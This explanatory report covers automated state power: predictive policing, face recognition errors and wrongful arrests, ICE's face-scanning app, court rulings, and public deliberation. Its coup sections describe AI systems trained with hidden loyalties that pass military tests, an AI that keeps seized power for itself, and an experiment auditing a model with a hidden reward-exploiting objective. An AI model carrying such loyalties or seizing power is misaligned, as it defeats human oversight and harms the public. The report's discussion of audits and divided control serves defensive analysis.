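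Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or murder than a comparison group, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The RAND team thought this was probably because officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, although the model could also have identified real gunmen. Commanders had received little guidance on what else to do with the list.

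The department said later versions were better, but the RAND results cover only the first version, so they can't confirm or refute this. By then the model was scoring nearly 400,000 people. The department stopped using it in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised the model's unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had not led to convictions. The pilot was at least independently evaluated, which the New Orleans list never was in the same form, but the department expanded the scoring anyway.

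### How a face match works

Face recognition software converts a photograph into a series of numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for another photograph. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software reports a possible match. With a lower threshold, it finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also wrongly matches more people who look like them.

The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A camera that compares passers-by with a watch list of 10,000 people will give about one false alert for every 100 faces. A detective who searches 10 million driving licence photographs at the same setting will get ten wrong candidates on average. Police therefore need a much stricter threshold for a large database, or a person who can recognise that all ten are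 wrong.

Britain has the most detailed public figures on live face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 its vans scanned about 3.1 million faces and gave 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. The deployments led to 962 arrests. On these figures, more than 99 per cent of alerts were correct. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though ten errors are too few to measure bias precisely. The counts also do not show how many wanted people the system missed.

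Searches of stored photographs have a worse record. In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported on tests of the software that British forces use to search the police national database. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce this bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. They reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. The remaining bias was partly the police's choice, because they had tried a setting with much less bias and abandoned it.

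### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurred image of the thief with Williams's old driving licence photograph. Detectives had then shown a photo line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the surveillance video but had not seen the theft in person. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

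The line-up was not an independent check on the software's match. Software that searches millions of faces for someone who resembles the thief will often find a close lookalike, and a witness asked to pick out the thief is then likely to pick the lookalike. An alibi or a phone record would have been a better test. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

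A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches. In most of them, officers had skipped basic checks. The true number is unknown, since police often leave the technology out of their reports, as in New Orleans, and a suspect who pleads guilty may never learn how police identified him. The known cases are few compared with the many searches American police run, and mistaken witnesses put people in jail long before face recognition existed. Sania and colleagues list poor compliance by users among the features that nullify human oversight, and the Detroit case fits that finding.

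### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

During Joe Biden's presidency, US Customs and Border Protection developed Mobile Fortify, a phone app for agents near the southern border. Under Donald Trump, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in cities across the country. An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app can return a name and sometimes an immigration status. Officials said agents had used it more than 100,000 times and that it had led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. This is plausible because an agent without the app might detain someone for hours to identify them. No public data show how much the app reduces such detentions or how often it gives a wrong name.

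The public learned of ICE's face recognition phone app from leaked emails in the summer of 2025. Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό* cites a later report, based on internal documents, that people cannot refuse a scan. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security, arguing that its use of the app goes far beyond what Congress has allowed. The same month, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to limit such apps to identification at ports of entry.

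La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reports that the department classifies the app as "high impact" but was still studying its effects after agents had started using it. The department also says that agents must confirm every result and may not use it as the sole or main basis for action. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told his staff that a match was "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. If Thompson is right, an American citizen could lose the most obvious way to correct a false match. Records of how agents resolved such conflicts would show which account is more accurate.

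ICE has also planned to give a version of the app to local police who work under its authority, as Cox reported in June (*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anderson reported that some of them already had access (*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026). More than 1,000 agencies could receive the app. It would search more than 250 million records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. The officer would then receive either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE.

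This design protects privacy because a local officer does not see a stranger's whole file. But the officer also has no matched photograph to check or name to ask about, so he depends on what ICE tells him when he uses the code. The privacy document lists a launch date of 24 September 2025, a day before ICE's privacy office approved it, but also describes the app as still in development. City councils would not necessarily have to vote on the app, because the agreements that let local officers enforce immigration law are already in place.

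### *Loomis* and *Bridges*

Two court rulings, one American and one British, set conditions on these tools without banning them. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison after the judge cited his high COMPAS risk score. He argued that he could not challenge the score because its supplier kept the method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such a score as long as it does not determine the sentence. It also required reports containing a score to carry written warnings that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

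The ruling left judges to decide how much the score had influenced them. A judge can sincerely write that it was one factor among many, and no one can tell whether the sentence would have been shorter without it. The warnings are also difficult to act on, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still does not know by how much, or in which direction for the defendant in court. The court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the score, but he could not check how they were weighted. The PSA's weights, by comparison, are public. The court in The Hague later took a stricter view of secrecy in the SyRI case. Abiri cites an argument by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks that judges should sometimes demand explanations so that their review is meaningful.

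Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned his face while he was shopping and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in his favour on three grounds. The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe privacy rights. The force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse that failure.

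However, the court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate, so police could continue once they had fixed the faults. *Bridges* later led South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police to have their software tested by the National Physical Laboratory, a government institute, whereas *Loomis* had not required such testing. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the live system's accuracy did not differ significantly by race or sex at the recommended threshold, but that at lower thresholds it falsely matched Black people more often than others.

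The British court did not say how much testing is enough, how long a watch list may be or how serious an offence must be to put someone on it. It also did not consider searches of stored photographs, where the larger bias became known five years later. Parliament had still passed no statute specifically on police face recognition when the government began consulting on one in December 2025.

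## The loss of people who can refuse orders

An automated weapon or welfare system that makes no mistakes can still do terrible harm if it carries out an order that a soldier or clerk would have refused. Some researchers think the loss of people who can refuse could be the gravest result of automating the state. They argue that a ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to clear a square or arrest his opponents, and these people sometimes refuse. Once machines can do their work, he no longer needs their consent. A small group that would otherwise have had too few followers could then take or keep power against almost everyone's wishes. This could happen within days, through a coup, or over decades without anyone planning it.

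### A coup without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines sudden seizures of power. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so plotters would not need to automate a whole army. In one scenario, a government that fears war rushes robot soldiers into service. Their developers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and the robots follow him when he gives an illegal order. In another, the head of an AI company has his systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, which pass the army's tests and later act on his behalf. A group with a large lead in hacking could also seize control of someone else's military robots.

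Loyal machines could be even more useful to a ruler after the coup. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups. A dictator who could replace his generals and guards with machines would have much less to fear from insiders, which is why Forethought thinks such a regime could last indefinitely.

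This assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges wide disagreement about when such systems will exist, if ever. Lavender and Maven are not systems of this kind, since the armies that use them still consist of people.

A comment in LessWrong's discussion of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that a plotter would also have to trust the AI to seize power for him, with few humans left to control it, and that it might keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not help the public if a reckless one went ahead.

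### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way people could lose power, without anyone plotting it. People influence a state openly by voting, but also because the state needs their taxes, work and military service. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may be greater. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing recruits has a reason to extend political rights. If taxes on AI companies paid for most of the budget and machines staffed the ministries and the police, the government would lose those reasons even if elections continued.

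The early stages might be pleasant, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, meaning that people live well but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they could lose their basic freedoms too.

The main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. This comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has grown rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, because many cost the state more than they pay in tax, yet politicians court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those votes count only because officials and soldiers, whom the state still needs, uphold the result. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026),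 a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the state still needed most of its staff, the process might stop partway.

There is some evidence that existing systems are moving states in this direction. Sania and colleagues expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in varying combinations. These features include official records that the police repurpose and safeguards that exist mainly on paper. However, all six systems studied were for surveillance, predictive policing or similar work, so they are weak evidence about automation in general.

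Keeping people who can refuse orders is a better defence against coups than against gradual disempowerment. A coup involves an order that someone can recognise and refuse, whereas gradual disempowerment might involve only a series of sensible savings. When Australian officials left the telephone number off the Robodebt letters, for example, nobody had asked them to weaken democracy, and a conscientious clerk would have had little reason to resign over it.

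### How often people refuse

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which only 227 succeeded, so plotters cannot count on everyone's obedience. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent, and campaigns were much more likely to win when members of the security forces changed sides. This association probably exaggerates the effect of defection, because soldiers also abandon a government when they see it is about to fall.

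The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is a famous example. On 18 August senior Soviet officials, among them the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had President Mikhail Gorbachev confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they announced that they had taken power and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building with thousands of supporters around it. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit and several army commanders balked. The assault did not take place, and the coup collapsed the next day.

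The officers told this story after the coup had failed, when they had good reason to say they had refused, and it is disputed whether anyone gave a final order to attack. Their story could be true even if no one did, since leaders who hear doubts from their commanders may decide not to give an order that could expose their own weakness. But the same army obeyed in October 1993, after some hesitation by its generals, when Yeltsin, by then in a violent conflict with parliament, ordered tanks to fire on the same building.

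In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched past thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, a member of the party leadership, promised to call back. By the time he did, the police had withdrawn and the march was nearly over. The officials were avoiding responsibility for a massacre more than they were refusing orders. A program with standing instructions to clear the road might have carried them out before Krenz called back.

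A single refusal can also achieve nothing. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops took part in the killings in June.

The most discouraging evidence on whether people will refuse orders comes from occupied Poland. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. On 13 July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village, except for men fit for labour. He offered to excuse older policemen who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen men stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those assigned to shoot continued until they had killed some 1,500 people. Daniel Goldhagen, another historian, disputes Browning's emphasis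 on conformity and attributes the killing to hatred of Jews. On either explanation, most of the men took part even though they could have refused without serious punishment.

These cases suggest that refusal protects some people much better than others. In Moscow and Leipzig, armed men faced crowds of their fellow citizens in public and did not know who would win. At Józefów, the policemen faced a despised minority in a conquered country, and their own side was firmly in control. Replacing people with machines would therefore remove a considerable protection against coups and a weaker one against the persecution of minorities and foreigners. The weaker protection would still be a loss, because the shootings distressed many of the policemen, and their commanders later left more of the killing to auxiliaries.

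Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, however. If all 20 followed the first to decide, the chance would be 90 per cent even without machines.

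### Technicians, suppliers and strikers

Automated forces would still depend on people for a long time. Around 2011, the US Air Force needed more than 150 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. People have to repair the aircraft, load its weapons and maintain its communications, and any of them could refuse. A small quadcopter's battery lasts less than an hour, so a crew could ground a fleet of quadcopters within hours by refusing to recharge it.

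Refusals further down the supply chain take longer to have an effect. In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service engines from Chilean air force jets of the type that had bombed the presidential palace in the previous year's coup. The engines stayed at the factory for four years, but General Pinochet ruled until 1990. A boycott like this can weaken a regime that needs spare parts, but it cannot stop a coup that takes only a few days.

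Civilians can defeat a coup quickly when they refuse together to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike across Germany, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused him money. He gave up within a week. But refusal had also helped the coup, because the elected government fled after army commanders declined to fire on the rebels. Soldiers who refuse orders can bring down a democracy as well as save one, so machines that reliably obeyed an elected government might make some coups harder.

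Forethought expects AI to eventually replace strikers too, since machines could do the repairs and run the power stations. If armies automate their weapons before their workshops, technicians will still be able to stop the machines for a time. But a technician is in a worse position to refuse than a soldier in the street. She may not know what the drone she is charging will do, and a ruler can vet and pay 50 technicians much more carefully than 50,000 soldiers.

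### Machines that refuse illegal orders

One proposed remedy is to make the machines refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require this of AI agents in sensitive government posts. An AI agent here means a system that can do a person's work on a computer. The paper calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen", because they would obey the law only when breaking it might get their masters into trouble. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter essay, adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any power.

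Their example of a prison warden shows why existing law may not be enough. A prisoner must take medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under the federal statute on violations of constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. An AI warden is not a "person" under that statute. The staff are not liable, because the AI deceived them, and in some states the prisoner cannot sue the state either, so nobody would owe him damages.

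O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on the agent itself without making it a legal person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for legal precedents for this arrangement and questions how technically feasible it is. A legal duty alone would not pay for the prisoner's eyes, so the remedy depends on the agent refusing to forge the note.

### Who decides what the law means

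An agent that follows the law needs an interpretation of it. If the agent relied on its own, it might reach a conclusion that no human lawyer would accept and then act on that conclusion across the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore some things that affect how real cases end, such as its own ability to bribe a judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

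In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that would sometimes reject these interpretations. If it could not, a president might be able to get AI agents to carry out an illegal order by declaring it legal.

If judges have the last word, one district judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country instead. Forethought is concerned about even the highest court. Courts' power is currently limited by people's willingness to refuse an absurd ruling. If judges today claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, soldiers would probably ignore them, but AI agents trained to defer completely to a court would obey.

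Law-following AI agents are no safeguard if the law itself is the problem. A leader with a loyal majority can change the law before giving his orders. He may not even need to, because governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let him enforce minor rules strictly against his opponents, and a law-following agent might have no grounds to refuse. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people fleeing to the West in some circumstances, and a machine that followed the law as the authorities applied it would have fired. After reunification, German courts convicted guards and senior officials, including Egon Krenz, holding that such a law could not excuse the killings.

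A machine could instead have moral rules that override the law, but whoever wrote those rules would gain enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate standard, which is persuasive in a working democracy because citizens can change the law. They would also have agents follow core parts of the constitution, which offers some protection against bad statutes while the courts remain independent. Law-following machines are therefore a promising defence against an illegal coup but a poor one against a government that dismantles democracy by legal means. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues call the technology only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

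### Dividing control and finding hidden loyalties

Another approach is to prevent any one person from commanding enough machines to seize power. Forethought suggests putting small groups of weapons under different officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups. It also recommends buying military AI from several developers and fitting an off-switch that does not rely on the AI. Some suppliers also set their own limits in contracts. If three officials must approve an order, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of backing a coup, the chance that all three approve is 0.8 per cent. But a president who appoints all three could make their approval almost certain, so the approvers need to come from institutions the president doesn't control.

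Governments already divide their forces to prevent coups. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin finds that coups are less likely to succeed where several armed forces balance one another. But creating a new force can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, and a failed coup can turn into a civil war between the rival forces. Shared control also slows an army's response, which is a bigger problem during an invasion than when the army faces a crowd in the capital.

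Dividing control of the machines offers little protection if they all secretly obey the same person. Forethought would therefore ban hidden loyalties and train AI systems to refuse to help insert them. It notes that inserting one may not currently be illegal. To enforce the ban, more than one person would review all the code used to develop a model, and auditors would examine the model's internal workings and training data. They would also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model to detect later tampering.

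One experiment provides modest evidence that such audits can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed. But the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the model's training, and nobody with control of a company was trying to hide it. An executive who directed both the developers and the auditors would be much harder to catch.

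A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove any of these protections. Forethought replies that he could not change a supplier's contract on his own, and that many people who might exploit an easy opportunity would not work for years to create one. Both points are plausible, but they depend on adopting the protections before anyone has a strong reason to oppose them.

In an appendix, Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. If people rebelled, only human soldiers could act against them. This would keep soldiers in the confrontations where they have been most likely to refuse orders, though a government could still try to evade the rule by calling its opponents foreign agents or giving the machines to the police. The rule would not protect people abroad, who sometimes need a soldier like Hugh Thompson,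 an American helicopter pilot. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, he landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers.

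## Public opinion, citizens' forums and local votes

Ordinary limits on weapons and police technology need public support, as would safeguards against a coup carried out by machines. Polls suggest that most people want a human to decide on lethal force, but that many change their answer when the question mentions a foreign rival or a lower error rate for machines.

### How wording changes the answer

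In a study published in 2016, Michael Horowitz tested how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. He asked some people a plain question about whether they supported the weapons, and told others that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Of those asked the plain question, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the "public conscience", a standard that the Martens Clause in the law of war applies to matters no treaty covers.

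Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found about 55 per cent of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only the weapons' possible advantages. None of his scenarios had robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had told some participants the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and that he wanted to see whether known opposition would survive favourable arguments. He also thinks most people know so little about the subject that even a neutral question may record opinions they form on the spot. His experiment is good evidence that a government could win support by stressing the advantages, but Carpenter is right that it cannot show what people would think after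 hearing both sides.

Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports a much larger poll, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Its question mentioned a United Nations review of the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications", which hints at a problem, but gave no information about their accuracy. India was the only country where a majority supported the weapons, and the Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the country as a whole. Among opponents, who could give more than one reason, 66 per cent said machines should not be allowed to kill and 42 per cent feared technical failures. A campaign for a ban commissioned the poll, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) quotes the campaign's coordinator, who used the result to call for negotiations.

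Two US surveys, one by Brookings in 2018 and one reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (2025), asked people for their general view of the technology and then what they would think if other countries were developing it first. The table also includes Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about choosing targets.

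| Survey | What people considered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 28 countries, 2020–21 | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 21% | 61% |
| Brookings, US, 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Brookings, US, 2018 | The same, if adversaries already are | 45% | 25% |
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | The same, if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% |
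| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, March 2026 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

In both American comparisons, opponents led by 9 points on the general question, but supporters led by about 20 when the question mentioned a rival. Officials who say a rival is ahead can therefore gain public consent as well as a military argument, whether or not the claim is true.

Claims about accuracy also strongly affect public opinion. In the *Algorithmic Aversion?* experiment, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion moved quickly in its favour when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that commanders would be responsible for civilian deaths made no clear difference. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the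 public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found similar responses to information about risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Public consent based on such information is poorly founded if the test results behind it are unreliable.

### Nine countries in 2026

Jungherr and colleagues asked about a wider range of military software. They had Ipsos survey 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Finland, Taiwan and China. Quotas kept each sample close to the local online population in age, sex and region. The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so nearly all of it came before the war with Iran.

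Participants rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and within each group the software's share of the decision increased from one use to the next. The table shows average ratings in four of the countries.

| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
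| Recommending evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses on average, and the automatic defence system in the last row had the lowest rating everywhere. Full automation lowered ratings most when it involved killing. Americans rated a system that carries out attacks 0.52 points lower than one that suggests them, but rated a system that controls the jamming drones only 0.16 points lower than one that recommends evacuation routes. Even so, the United Kingdom was the only country whose average for the automatic defence system fell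 below 4, the middle of the scale.

General attitudes to AI predicted support better than anything else the survey measured. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point on a seven-point rating of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, averaged across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. The belief that machines must never make lethal decisions was almost unrelated to average support across the six uses, though it predicted lower support for the automatic system. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, so two people in the same country often differed far more than two national averages did.

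People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that they may want their own side to have a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. For example, the average Taiwanese participant agreed both that Taiwan should do everything it can to prevent attacks by expansionist states, including using force, and that military force is never justified.

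Americans' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7. If they had applied that principle strictly, they would have rated the automatic system close to 1 instead of 4.31. But the question about that system described a defence against "enemy units" and did not mention civilians. Americans also gave a favourable average rating to AI that identifies possible targets, but a few weeks later most respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll opposed AI that selects them. The strike on the Minab school happened between the two surveys, the later one was by telephone, and "select" suggests more authority than "identify". The surveys cannot show which of these differences mattered.

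### Why a poll is not deliberation

People answering a poll have seconds to reply, cannot question witnesses, have no power over the result and must accept the sponsor's choice of question. ARI (2026), an advocacy group's poll, asked whether the US military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, and 66 per cent said yes. Respondents worried about only one of these uses could not say so. In a poll published by the think tank ITIF (2026), 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision on lethal force, a standard that an officer approving a target every 20 seconds would meet.

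A survey can get more considered answers by giving people information and arguments first. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one in which 1,202 American adults read a briefing and arguments that experts from both sides had checked. The survey asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, including that a ban could give enemies the upper hand. More people found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74 per cent ended up supporting a treaty with an agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024.

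This result is consistent with majority support for building the weapons if other nations did so first. A person can prefer that nobody has them and still not want to be on the only side without them, like the states in the adoption game described earlier. Polls that cover only one of these situations give a misleading picture of public support for either campaigners or generals.

### Citizens' juries and councils

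A citizens' jury is a small group of people, usually chosen to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, took part in two such juries, in Coventry and Manchester, on how far automated decisions should be explained. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. Jurors heard from expert witnesses and compared accurate systems that were hard to explain with less accurate ones that were clearer. They mostly preferred accuracy in two medical cases, but valued an explanation at least as much in recruitment and in choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The regulator used the findings in its 2020 guidance, which advises organisations to adapt explanations to the setting.

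The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 people in 2020. It recruited a diverse group in Bristol and Manchester, and held extra workshops with groups the technology might disadvantage, including disabled people and ethnic minorities. Members questioned police, regulators, developers and campaigners about face recognition and similar tools, then made 30 recommendations. They wanted broader legislation, an independent body with real authority and minimum standards for any system in use, but did not call for a total ban.

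The British government did not have to respond. For a time it moved the other way, with a bill that would have abolished the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, but the bill lapsed at the 2024 election. In December 2025 it opened a consultation that considered new legislation and a new oversight body. By then lawyers, regulators and campaigners had made similar demands, so it is hard to credit the council with the change.

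These juries are good evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical question and distinguish between uses. The jurors had information and time, which poll respondents lack, but no power to refuse a system. The sponsor also chose the topic and the witnesses. A government could give a jury more influence by promising beforehand to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why not.

Random selection alone does not guarantee that the people most affected take part. About 4 per cent of people in England and Wales are Black. If organisers drew 18 jurors at random, there would be a 48 per cent chance of having no Black juror (0.96<sup>18</sup>), and even with 50 jurors the chance would be 13 per cent. Organisers therefore have good reason to set quotas or hold separate workshops, especially for a technology that makes more mistakes with some groups.

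### How a surveillance ordinance works

Some American cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, have laws that give their elected councils a vote on surveillance technology. The ACLU and other groups began promoting such laws in 2016, and about two dozen places have since adopted some version. Oakland, California, passed one of the strongest in 2018.

If Oakland's police want a new camera system, they must notify the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of residents appointed by the mayor and council, before they seek the money. They then write a policy on who may use the system and how long they may keep the data, and an impact report that covers the system's purpose, cost, effects on civil liberties, record elsewhere and possible alternatives. The commission discusses both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the proposal.

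The council then holds its own hearing and votes. It may approve the system only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy protects civil liberties and that no less harmful alternative would work as well. If it approves, the police must report every year on how they used the system, whom they shared data with, what complaints they received and whether the system worked. The council can then change the policy or end the system's use.

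The ordinance also covers gifts, new uses of old equipment and agreements to use another organization's system. Officials in New Orleans used these routes, among others, to avoid a vote. In an emergency the police can act first, but they must report to the council afterwards.

### Compliance, approvals and missing algorithms

Some cities have found these laws difficult to carry out. San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave departments a year to submit every existing surveillance technology for review. Officials counted several hundred, could not finish in time and obtained an extension. New York's weaker 2020 law requires the police to publish policies but gives the council no vote. In 2022 the city's police inspector general found that the department had largely met the letter of the law, but that its policies used standard wording and grouped different technologies together, so readers learned little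 about each one.

Outright refusals seem to be rare, though the evidence comes from individual cities, not a full count. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board advised against a network of street cameras with number-plate readers, and the council approved it anyway. A high approval rate could mean that councils defer to the police, or that departments drop or rewrite proposals likely to fail. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the first draft of each proposal with the version that passed and count the proposals that never reached a vote.

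Legal definitions of surveillance can also leave out algorithms. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft compared Seattle's ordinance with laws in five other cities. They found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. This is an easy mistake to make, since a number-plate reader looks like a camera but uses software to read the plates. A council that considers only where the cameras are placed may never ask how often they misread a plate. Software that scores people from records the city already holds, such as a fraud model, may not count as surveillance and so could fall outside the law.

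A ban avoids some arguments about details. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own agencies to use face recognition, and more than a dozen other cities followed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked officers elsewhere to run searches for them despite their cities' bans. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match, and Austin's received results from at least 13 searches. The ban had not prevented San Francisco's breaches, but the police department had disclosed them in a summary it gave to the city's legislature.

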